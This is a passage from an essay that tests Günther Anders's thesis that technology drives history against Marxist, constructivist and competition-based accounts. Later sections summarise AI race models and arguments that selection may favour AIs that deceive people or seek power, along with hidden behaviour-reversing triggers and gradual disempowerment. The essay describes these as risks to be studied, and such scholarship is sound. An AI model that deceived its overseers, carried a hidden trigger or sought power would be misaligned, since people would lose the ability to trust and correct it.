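The media theorist Christian Fuchs quotes the second of these descriptions in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. Fuchs admires Anders and denies that he was a determinist. In Fuchs's reading, Anders thought that society and technology shape each other. But Fuchs also holds that the "world machine" Anders wrote about is really global capitalism, and that Anders took over a Marxist argument without acknowledging it.

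A good deal of evidence supports Fuchs's reading. In volume 1, Anders says broadcasting is bland because programmes are commodities, which have to be easy to consume. He also complained that Heidegger ignored how technologies serve, in a phrase Fuchs quotes, "the profit need of the class that owns the means of production". Marxists make the same complaint about Anders. But Fuchs's reading works only if Anders meant capitalism whenever he wrote "machine", and in volume 2 Anders considers and rejects that possibility.

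Dawsey, writing about volume 1, is more critical. He asks what became of capital accumulation, competition and the way owners shape technology to suit their interests. Anders had written that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a proletarian one, and that the Promethean gap affects people of every rank. Dawsey doubts that such a theory leaves any room for conflict between workers and owners, and he notes that Anders turned away from class analysis during the unexpected prosperity of the mid-1950s.

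Anders is right that the bomb would kill people of every class, but a particular group may still be responsible for the danger, just as a landlord who saved money on the wiring may be responsible for a fire that threatens all the tenants.

Dawsey also raises the charge that Anders made a fetish of technology. Marx used "fetishism" to mean treating a power that comes from relations between people as if it belonged to things. A coat seems to have a price just as it has a weight, but it has a price only because people produce and trade in a certain way. Similarly, an assembly line seems to command the workers, but the command comes from the employer. Dawsey does not decide whether the charge is fair. The passages of volume 2 where Anders traces the rapid turnover of products to capitalism count somewhat in his favour.

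Anders did not simply overlook capital. Dawsey argues in an earlier article, *Marxism and technocracy* (2019), that Anders developed his philosophy in response to a Marxism that focused too much on property and class struggle and too little on what mechanisation does to people. Some Marxists also saw this gap. Slater (1980), in *Outlines of a Critique of Technology*, remarks that Marxists had disagreed about almost everything since Marx's death except technology, which they rarely considered a problem.

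The Marxist alternative has a difficulty too, because capital is not a person either. The historian Moishe Postone, in *Time, Labor and Social Domination* (1993), argued that for the mature Marx the subject of history is capital, not the working class. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, calls the book a definitive break with readings of Marx that centre on class. Postone hoped that by abolishing this subject, people could for the first time become the subjects of their own social practices. Blunden (2005) objects that Postone leaves nobody to do the abolishing, and calls the result the basis for a religion rather than a revolution. One could raise the same objection to Anders, since he thought it totally unlikely that humanity would unite against technology.

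### The same machines in East and West

Anders replies to the Marxists that a change of owner would not help. He argues that technology has established its dictatorship everywhere, whatever the economic system, and carries on after a political upheaval "as if nothing had happened". Marx held that politics and ideas rest on an economic base, but Anders suspects that even economic programmes may be superstructures that people put up to meet technical requirements. He concludes that it would be senseless to expect the end of capitalism to free people at work and in their leisure, because their lack of freedom results much more from technology than from property relations.

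One of Anders's arguments that technology has become the subject of history is weak. He says that neither Washington nor Moscow could exist without telephones and nuclear reactors. But neither could have existed without bread, and bread did not determine their history.

Anders's argument is much stronger when he turns to the factory. He observes that the socialist states took over dehumanising methods of work unchanged. In 1914 Lenin called Taylor's system the enslavement of man by the machine, but in 1918, once in power, he wanted Soviet Russia to study and teach it. Soviet factories later held output contests and honoured the winners as heroes of labour. According to Anders, the winning shift had merely managed, with its tongue hanging out, to keep up with a faster machine, and had not really competed with other shifts. He was just as sarcastic about the socialist claim to have abolished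 unemployment. He thought that because automation reduces the number of workers a country needs, a government that boasts of full employment is boasting of its backwardness.

Since employers were now as co-historical as their workers, Anders called them all proletarians. The old class struggle seemed irrelevant to him compared with the opposition between technology and humanity.

He doubted that planning would help. In a section heading he calls the planned economy "the system tailored to technology", since a plan is supposed to give machines the dependable surroundings they need. Socialists introduced planning to satisfy human needs, but Anders feared that the needs of the machines would determine the plans, making them as incompatible with human needs as the pursuit of profit is. He therefore asked about the loopholes in a less centralised economy. He knew that reactionaries would welcome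 the question, but thought it would be cowardly not to ask it.

This overstates the planners' control over Soviet industry. Deliveries were so unreliable that factories hoarded materials and sent out fixers, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", to obtain the supplies they were due under the plan.

Anders's tenth thesis, that poor countries need technology more than warnings about it, is also part of his reply. On this view, the right attitude to machines depends on how many a country has, regardless of whether it is capitalist or communist. But tractors save a starving person only if that person can get some of the grain. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943 killed people mainly because they could no longer afford food, while the total supply was not exceptionally low. If Sen is right, ownership still matters, because the starving Indian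 in Anders's example needs an income or a piece of land at least as much as he needs a tractor.

### After 1989

Anders lived to see his reply tested. Between 1989 and 1991 communist rule ended in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and new governments sold off factories and mines. In several respects events bore him out. Workers went on serving the same machines after their factories passed from the state to private owners. The Soviet missiles passed to new governments, and Russia kept its share aimed at much the same targets. In China the Communist Party stayed in power and brought back private business. The country's factories came to make telephones for the whole world, and the workers assembling them could hardly have learned from the work itself which party was in power.

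However, political change did make a difference. Russian men born in 1990 could expect to live about 64 years, and those born in 1994 fewer than 58. In those four years the country kept its technology but changed its economic and political system very fast, which was a disaster for many people.

The ownership of industry also affected what engineers could build. After the war, East and West Germany started with the same engineering tradition. West German car makers needed customers, so they kept bringing out new models. East Germany built the Trabant 601 from 1964 until shortly before the state disappeared, with few changes, and buyers waited ten years or more for one. The factory's engineers developed successors, but the party leadership stopped these projects because it wanted to spend the money on other things.

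Anders also expected political differences to shrink as technology became more dominant. China and the United States now use very similar machines, but Chinese citizens still cannot vote their government out. The two Koreas have grown further apart politically since 1953.

Some Marxists would reject the test. They hold that the Soviet Union was itself a kind of capitalism, in which the state accumulated capital and paid wages, so its factories could not show what machinery would be like without capital. This may be true, but if every industrial society so far counts as capitalist, nobody has any evidence of what industry would be like without capital, and these Marxists can only hope that people would then control their machines. Anders has the opposite problem, since in every country whose condition he blames on technology, somebody also had an interest in growth.

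### Who chose the design

Owning a machine is only one way to control it, and the important decisions often come earlier, when engineers and their clients design it. In the late 1970s, historians and sociologists began to study these decisions in detail. They looked for moments when a machine could have turned out differently and asked who ruled out the alternative.

The American historian David Noble found such a moment in the automation of machine tools, which cut metal parts for aircraft, engines and other machines. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he compares two methods that engineers developed in the United States after the Second World War. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape so that it could repeat them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office described the part mathematically and produced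 a punched tape for the machine to follow. General Electric, among others, built working record-playback machines in the late 1940s.

Noble holds that numerical control won because the US Air Force and factory managers chose it. The Air Force paid for the method's development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later for more than a hundred machines in its contractors' factories. Managers liked numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office, at a time when strikes had made them anxious about their workers. Record-playback would have preserved the machinists' skill, but they had no say in the choice.

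Numerical control had one great technical advantage, which was that it could produce curved aircraft parts that no machinist could cut accurately enough to record. This explains why the Air Force wanted it, but not why record-playback also disappeared from ordinary workshops, where most parts were simpler and the programming was expensive. Noble also describes a state-owned arms factory at Kongsberg in Norway, where machinists corrected the programs themselves, while managers in comparable American plants tried to reserve this task for programmers. So even after numerical control was adopted, the technology did not determine who controlled the work.

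Noble's case only partly supports the Marxists. The managers wanted control over labour, as Marx would have expected, but the money came from a military service that had its own reasons and cared more about performance than cost.

Nobody had that kind of power in the history of the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used this history in a 1984 article that became a model for the social construction of technology, the view that social groups settle what a device is for and when it is good enough. On the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and danger, but for women in long skirts and older men the bicycle was unsafe. In 1879 Henry Lawson designed an alternative, a low bicycle with a chain that drove the rear wheel.

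The low bicycle took almost two decades to become the standard. The air-filled tyre helped, though its makers had offered it as a solution to vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind being shaken, thought the tyre ridiculous until riders began to win races with it. Buyers, manufacturers and racers, each for their own reasons, together replaced the high-wheeled bicycle with the low one.

A determinist need not find this very convincing. Once a chain and gears made a small wheel as fast as a big one, the high bicycle had little appeal left except to riders who liked the danger. The groups may have influenced how long the change took more than how it ended. Winner raised a different objection in 1993, that such studies cover the groups who had a say in the design but leave out those who had none, as well as everyone who later had to live with the result.

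Nuclear missiles are a better test of Anders's thesis, because he regarded them as the purest case of technology making demands. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that there was nothing natural about missiles becoming more and more accurate. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required warheads to land very close to them. The Navy at first planned to use its submarine missiles against cities, in retaliation, so missing by a mile or so made little difference, and the office in charge of them long resisted paying for greater accuracy.

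The alternative was an arsenal good enough to deter an attack but too inaccurate to disarm an enemy. According to MacKenzie, it was rejected by Air Force planners, by Charles Stark Draper's guidance laboratory, which promoted ever better instruments, and by officials in Washington who in the 1970s wanted the President to be able to strike military targets. The Navy eventually got a submarine missile that could threaten silos as well. MacKenzie uses the airlines to show that the instruments did not have to improve in this direction. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they accepted an error that grew by about a nautical mile an hour. They asked for cheaper, more reliable systems, and manufacturers worked on those.

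### Whether more people could choose

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes such cases as a reason for hope. In *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology* he argues that culture shapes modern technology as deeply as it shaped the crafts, but that people inside a culture hardly notice this because the functions of their own devices seem self-evident. They notice it when a device is used abroad. A Roman keyboard, for instance, is awkward in China or Japan, where people write in characters that do not fit on it.

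Feenberg reasons that if designs already contain somebody's values, they could contain those of more people. One of his examples is the French Minitel, a small terminal that the state telephone company gave to millions of households in the 1980s so that they could look up numbers and other information. Users found a way to send each other messages, and talking to strangers soon became one of the main uses of the network. Another example is the steamboat boiler, which kept exploding and killing passengers on American rivers until Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. From then on a proper boiler was one that met the rules, and nobody now regards this as political interference in engineering.

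These examples show that people outside the design office can change a technology, and Anders gave too little thought to this. But Minitel users had no vote on whether France should have the network, and the steamboat passengers wanted safer boats rather than none. The democratic influence Feenberg describes affects how people build a technology more than whether they build it, and with nuclear weapons Anders cared only about whether people build them.

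### One avenue or several

The American economist Robert Heilbroner had given the determinist's side in a 1967 article, *Do Machines Make History?* He starts from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner thinks the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, because technology advances along a single "grand avenue". His evidence is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that inventors hardly ever leap far ahead of existing knowledge, and that experts can to some extent predict what will come next. Nobody could have built a power station in 1700, even on a king's orders, because nobody had the knowledge and no workshop could have made the parts.

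On this view, the case studies show people influencing only the details of technological development, not its direction. Machinists or programmers might have controlled the machine tools, but either way the tools became automatic. The case studies are also biased towards finding choices, because each examines one device during a few years when people quarrelled about it. Looking only at all industry over the last five centuries is similarly biased towards finding a trend.

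This answer is fair as far as the order of inventions goes. But Heilbroner also claims that machines shape society, above all by determining what kinds of workers it needs and how it organises and supervises them. Noble's evidence bears on this second claim, because if machinists at Kongsberg could do with numerical control what American managers would not allow, the machine did not determine the hierarchy around it. MacKenzie's evidence matters for a different reason. The danger of a crisis depended partly on whether each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, so a detail of design may have been as important for history as the general direction of technology.

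Heilbroner describes technical progress as a social activity that responds to incentives, and some societies have shown little interest in it. He concludes that technological determinism is a problem of only one period, "high capitalism and low socialism", when societies have set technical change free but have only rudimentary means of guiding it. Like Anders, he puts the United States and the Soviet Union in the same position, but he attributes it to people not yet having built the institutions to guide technology.

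The case studies therefore refute the idea that machines leave people no choice, but they do not show that people's choices change the overall direction of technology. Missile accuracy shows how hard it is to tell. Soviet designers also made their missiles much more accurate in the 1970s, although no American laboratory lobbied their government and no private Soviet company stood to profit. Heilbroner's idea that technology advances along a single avenue could explain this, but so could the fact that each side was watching the other.

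## Competition as the driver

In the introduction to volume 2, Anders, too, describes how the superpowers react to each other. One country's unused weapons threaten its enemy, which has to improve its own, and the first country then has to respond with still better ones. Fear of falling behind is enough to keep this going, even if neither government believes that everything feasible is compulsory, and the arsenals grow as if on their own.

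But Anders then adds that the United States needed the Soviet Union to justify its arms build-up, and would have had to invent it had it not existed. The joke, adapted from Voltaire's remark about God, reverses the explanation by implying that the Americans wanted the weapons first and used the enemy as an excuse. In a footnote he even counts the Cold War among the products of the American heavy-industry lobby. So within a few lines he treats the rivalry as both the cause of the weapons and a pretext for them.

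The Cold War offers evidence both that rivalry drove the arms build-up and that the rival was partly invented. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire, fewer than the Americans had. To that extent American politicians had invented their enemy. The Soviet Union then built hundreds of real missiles, partly because the Cuban crisis of 1962 had shown how far behind it was. When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States did not invent a rival of the same size, and its stockpile fell from about 22,000 nuclear warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994. If the technology itself had driven the build-up, losing the rival should have made little difference.

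### Selection by war and trade

The political scientist Allan Dafoe made rivalry the basis of a general theory in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He wanted to explain why scholars usually find choices in case studies and trends in long histories. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared this disagreement to one among scientists studying water. Some explain waves by the wind and others by thrown stones. Another notices that the sea rises and falls with the position of the moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss this observation merely because nobody yet knows how the moon could cause the change.

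Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. Historians who reject determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". All groups might ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt it too or lose customers, resources or territory. Eventually, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted it, whatever their members would have preferred.

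Governments usually act before a defeat. They can imagine losing a war and reform their armies in advance, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes. Competition can therefore shape a society during long periods of peace.

His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government brought gunmaking under central control and let it decline. Gunsmiths continued to make matchlocks, and farmers used them to scare animals off their fields, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese lost the technology. But Japan did stop keeping up with European weapons for some two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set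 out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, remarked that Japan could make this choice only because it was an island. The Tokugawa could also restrict guns without weakening themselves at home, because they had won a long series of civil wars and so no rival lord could gain by arming faster. Both reasons fit Dafoe's theory, because the Japanese had a choice for as long as nobody strong enough was competing with them.

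Dafoe is less convincing about British electricity. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its preference for local government, until the costs became excessive in the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament created the body that built the national grid, and most of the grid was running by the mid-1930s. The rising costs support Dafoe's argument, but Parliament made the decision in peacetime.

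The theory applies only under certain conditions. Dafoe's own main condition is that it covers whole societies over generations and leaves individual decisions open. The technology must also give its users an advantage in war or trade, and rivals must be able to reach each other. Competition does not favor one design over another when they perform about equally well. The theory is therefore compatible with the struggle over machine tools that Noble described, because a factory could compete with either machinists or programmers in charge of the programs. It also gives a reason for Heilbroner's "grand avenue" without attributing any purpose to machines.

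By 2025 Dafoe thought that military competition had declined a lot, which should weaken the mechanism. Wiblin pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe answered that politicians can still push through reforms by warning that an adversary is getting ahead. That is true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if an imagined defeat has the same effect as a real one, it is difficult to distinguish competition from a belief in competition. Dafoe concedes that one could equally well blame an ideology of military greatness. During the supposed missile gap, for example, Americans built missiles in response to Soviet ones that did not exist.

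### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race in which several teams try to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

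A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know how capable the other is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to compete as long as

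*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result that the leader's safety will be Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety will be only 0.25, and the chance of a disaster is 75 percent. The follower could win only by reducing its safety to 0.05, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with almost 0.3, which is much better than the 0.1 it would expect from losing.

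Both teams would prefer a lower risk, but neither can achieve it alone. Less enmity would reduce the risk considerably. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can adopt a safety level of 0.5, and at 0.2 it can take every precaution.

The paper's most surprising result is about information. Its general formulas assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Since precautions can lower a score by at most 1, a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

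| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 38% | 75% |
| Only their own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 79% |

In the model, ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has no special reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that the danger grows the more teams know about each other. That holds at the highest enmity, but when enmity and µ are both low enough, public information can be slightly safer than private information, as the table shows and they acknowledge.

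Adding teams usually increases the danger, as it does in the table. But it can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between two laboratories or established what a lead of 0.2 means in practice. The model also leaves out customers and assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Dafoe disputed this assumption for present-day AI, telling 80,000 Hours that developers care a great deal about safety because an assistant that doesn't behave as users intend is a bad product. But he also thought the market would not necessarily solve problems that products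 do not yet have, such as an AI that hides its aims. So the model fits best where customers cannot notice a missing precaution until it is too late.

### Fish farms and the selection of AIs

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected many situations in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead, until all of them are worse off. He named the pattern Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to whom modern people sacrifice what they love. Alexander used the god as an image for a process that harms everybody and that nobody wants.

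One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if all the owners use one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999, and the others are tempted to follow. Once 400 have done so, each of them earns $600, less than when everybody filtered. Still, none of them will switch his filter back on, because an owner who did so alone would earn only $301.

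The fish farm owners are as trapped as Anders's politicians on their assembly line, but competition makes them leave their working filters switched off. Because competition can prevent the use of a technology as well as compel it, it is a poor basis for the rule that people must use whatever they have made.

People also escape such traps more often than the example suggests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fishermen at Alanya in Turkey who had fought over the best places to fish. They made a list of places, drew lots for them every September, and moved one place along each day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. The fishermen enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who found another boat in his place on a good day had reason to complain. But they knew one another and could see who was cheating, which is much harder for competitors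 spread across the world.

Alexander hoped that people would build a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was strong enough to stop harmful competition everywhere. In his conversation with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe considered the related hope that several advanced AIs would cooperate so well that they would solve such problems as a by-product. He gave reasons to doubt this. AIs might have goals unlike any human's, or be willing to gamble everything at even odds. Developers could also give an AI a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, which would make it hard for others to trust. Alexander's single AI would not need to cooperate with equals, but a ruler without rivals is close to the total machine that Anders feared.

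Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the same idea to AIs themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them spread. Hendrycks argued that AIs meet these conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on those that succeeded, and stop using the rest. If a company gets ahead by letting its AI act without asking permission, others will build AIs that need less permission. He expected this to favour selfish systems, which deceive people or gain power when it helps them spread, even if no developer wants them.

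The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* (2025) that this process is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders have often chosen obedient animals to reproduce, and developers can likewise choose docile AIs, so selection need not favour selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision. The comparison with dog breeding is less reassuring about what breeders want, because they compete too, and some have bred prize-winning dogs that can hardly breathe.

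### When institutions no longer need people

Anders cites an April 1978 report in *Der Spiegel* that the Japanese company Kawasaki was boasting of an unmanned factory. He insists that no manager, however fanatical about efficiency, aims to put people out of work. Workers become superfluous because managers want to keep their plants from standing idle.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this to all of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems could not run without people. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Anybody who wants to sell coffee therefore has to please people with money to spend, most of whom earned it by being useful to somebody else.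 Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI does most of the work, this need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that depend on oil revenue. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might have refused an order. All of this could happen without an AI that seeks power or disobeys its owner. Firms hand over decisions to AI because slower competitors lose money, and governments do so because they fear other governments.

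The usual remedies may only move the problem. If a state taxes AI profits and supports everyone who has lost a job, people have an income again, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the mildest outcome, people live comfortably but decide little. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Anders thought industry still needed people as consumers, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may eventually do much of the buying as well.

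Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this is technological determinism in a new form, because it includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow them down, such as strikes, new laws and revolts. He mentions the Luddites and the English farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, and expects similar conflicts between those who live off AI and those who lose by it. He calls a sudden break of this sort a "social singularity". The expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to cause one before anyone has built such an AI.

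Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to look on quietly. But resistance can fail, as it did when the British army put down the Luddites. The farm workers in the Swing Riots of 1830 did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought their machine-breaking the most effective of the century. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they fear that a state with AI police could stop it early, which no state could do in 1830. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. But if Dafoe's mechanism works, the slower ones will come under pressure to catch up, as Japan did.

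*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises a different kind of objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that because the danger builds slowly, people will understand it much better once it has begun, and they could use powerful AI to respond. An AI with the right aims could also be less selfish and more competent than the people who now decide, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This is a fair point if the people who notice the problem still have the means to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these people will lose those means along the way, just as the owner of one fish farm can understand his situation and still be unable to change it.

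Two comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, show how close this debate comes to Anders's thesis. One commenter holds that AI is already largely the product of self-spreading ideas, such as patriotism about winning the race, and that people close to the work overrate their control over it. Anders would have agreed, although this commenter treats ideas rather than machines as the subject of history. Another commenter answers that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve the problem. It would help if people were free to switch the AI off, but a firm that would go bankrupt without its AI will not do so.

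### Rivals can make agreements

If competition is the driver, people can identify the rivals, bring them together to negotiate and send inspectors. They would not have these options if technology itself were the subject of history, because nobody can negotiate or sign an agreement with technology as such.

In the race between the two AI teams, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can expect 0.25 from racing and the follower 0.05. If both agreed to take every precaution, the leader could expect 1 and the follower 0.2, four times as much for each. But the follower would then be tempted to cheat, because by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 it would win and could expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.2. A promise is therefore not enough, and the leader will want to check what the follower is doing.

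This also qualifies the finding that information is dangerous. The model is about information on capability, which a team can use to judge how much risk it must take to win. Inspectors would provide information on safety, so a team could stop taking risks once it knew that the other had stopped. In practice inspectors would learn about both, and governments have often kept them out for that reason. Armstrong and colleagues see a similar conflict with secrecy, which can lower the risk in some races but makes it harder to build the trust an agreement requires. They also suggest merging teams or giving them common aims.

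In 1987, during the arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles and allow inspectors on each other's territory. By 1991 they had destroyed more than 2,600 of these missiles. The 1972 convention against biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The missile treaty did not last even with inspections, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. But the treaty removed missiles that both sides had built and deployed, which is hard to explain if technology directs history.

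Anders's advice that people should examine their own work, and refuse it if necessary, is less suited to a competitive race. A person or company that refuses alone may act admirably, but gives an advantage to those who carry on, unless the refusal also helps bring about a rule that applies to everyone. His appeal makes more sense as a way to build the public pressure that governments need before they will negotiate.

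Agreements become harder to reach as the number of players grows. Two governments could settle the missile treaty, but the changes Kulveit and colleagues fear would come from millions of firms, officials and consumers, most of whom do nothing an inspector could object to. In practice, a race with that many players can look much like the impersonal power Anders described.

### Products without a race

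Competition also fails to explain many products. In 1970 the American telephone company AT&T began selling its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh. It had spent years developing the device, although it had a near-monopoly on telephone service and no competitor was about to offer anything similar. Very few customers wanted one, and AT&T soon gave up. The Picturephone is a better example of Anders's odradeks than his surplus missiles are, because no rival forced AT&T to make it. The company's engineers could build it, and its managers expected people to want it.

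Rivalry explains the start of the atomic bomb project much better than it explains why so few of its members thought of stopping. The scientists who urged the American government to build the bomb feared that Germany would have one first. By the end of 1944 captured documents had shown that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because its purpose had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan still gave the government a military reason to continue, but Japan was not about to build a bomb either. Some of those who stayed wanted to know if the bomb would work, and many had become used to the task.

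Competition does not explain what people compete for. The Tokugawa lords once competed in war, but in peacetime they competed for rank at the shogun's court, which did little to improve their guns. Marx would answer that people compete for profit, which fits AT&T's later competitors better than the Soviet missile designers.

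## Is everything that can be made also made and used?

If Anders is right about the technological imperative, people cannot refuse a technology for good. If competition drives technology, they can do so only when the technology would give them little advantage, or when rivals can check that the others are refusing it too. Social constructivists would expect people to refuse any technology, however useful, wherever its opponents are strong enough.

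Any refusal to make or use a technology is easy to explain afterwards by saying that the technology can't have been worth much or that its opponents must have been strong. A fair test therefore depends on what people believed when they made the decision.

### The reactor that never started

Austria began building its first nuclear power plant in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna. The opposition started small. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by the House of Austrian History (hdgö), mentions eight people who marched through the country to warn about nuclear energy. In 1977 the conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant, while Kreisky's Social Democrats stood by it. The Social Democrats' youth organisation proposed a referendum. According to Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation society, the government agreed under pressure and expected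 a clear yes.

Austrians voted on 5 November 1978, when the plant was complete and its fuel was already on the site. Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* gives the result as 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour, so about 15,000 people could have reversed it by switching sides. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and a common explanation of the result is that conservatives voted no to get rid of him. But PLAGE, a Salzburg group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a survey which found that Kreisky had cost the opponents more votes than he brought them, because many Social Democrats who disliked the plant did not want to hurt him by voting no.

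In December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power unless a new referendum approved it. Supporters of the plant collected some 420,000 signatures in 1980, and the owners kept it ready to start until a last attempt in parliament failed in 1985. The Chernobyl accident a year later ended the argument, and in 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution. The refusal was expensive, since the plant had cost more than five billion schillings and electricity companies built another power station at nearby Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019.

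Anders, who lived in Vienna, signed his preface seven months after the vote. Within two days of the vote, the journalist Günther Nenning, a socialist and a friend of Kreisky's, had written that the Austrian people had defeated their rulers, in a passage that PLAGE reprints. If Nenning was right, the Austrians had done without a revolution what Anders thought co-historical people could achieve only through one.

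The Zwentendorf reactor is a clear exception to the rule that people must use what they have made for its intended purpose. Even if the rule allows thirty years for this, that period ended in 2008. A defender of Anders could reply that German companies ran reactors of the same type for decades, so somebody did use the invention. But Anders's commandment applies to everyone, so German use does not remove the Austrian exception.

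The vote fits the constructivist forecast only in part, because the government called it believing its opponents were weak. Bayer argues in *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* that although the opponents won the very close vote, the country's lasting consensus against nuclear power came mostly from politicians rather than from the movement.

### Weapons that governments held back

Anders had treated the neutron bomb as his crucial evidence. NATO planners wanted it for use against Soviet tanks, but President Carter postponed its production after protests in Western Europe and a quarrel with the West German government over who would take responsibility for stationing it there. In August 1981 President Reagan ordered production, and American factories made several hundred warheads, which the army stored in the United States. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George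 H. W. Bush decided to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons of this kind. Workers had dismantled the last neutron warheads by 2003.

The refusal of 1978 lasted only three years, as Anders would have predicted. But nobody fired one of these warheads in war, and the government destroyed them once it no longer faced an enemy with thousands of tanks in central Europe. Competition explains the decisions to build and destroy them better than a duty to use what exists.

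Fear of retaliation also explains when armies used poison gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Britain and Germany could, and neither used gas against the other in battle. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain. They advised against it, partly because the Germans would retaliate. In 1943 one of Hitler's chemical experts had wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Meanwhile his regime used gas to murder more than two million people who could not retaliate.

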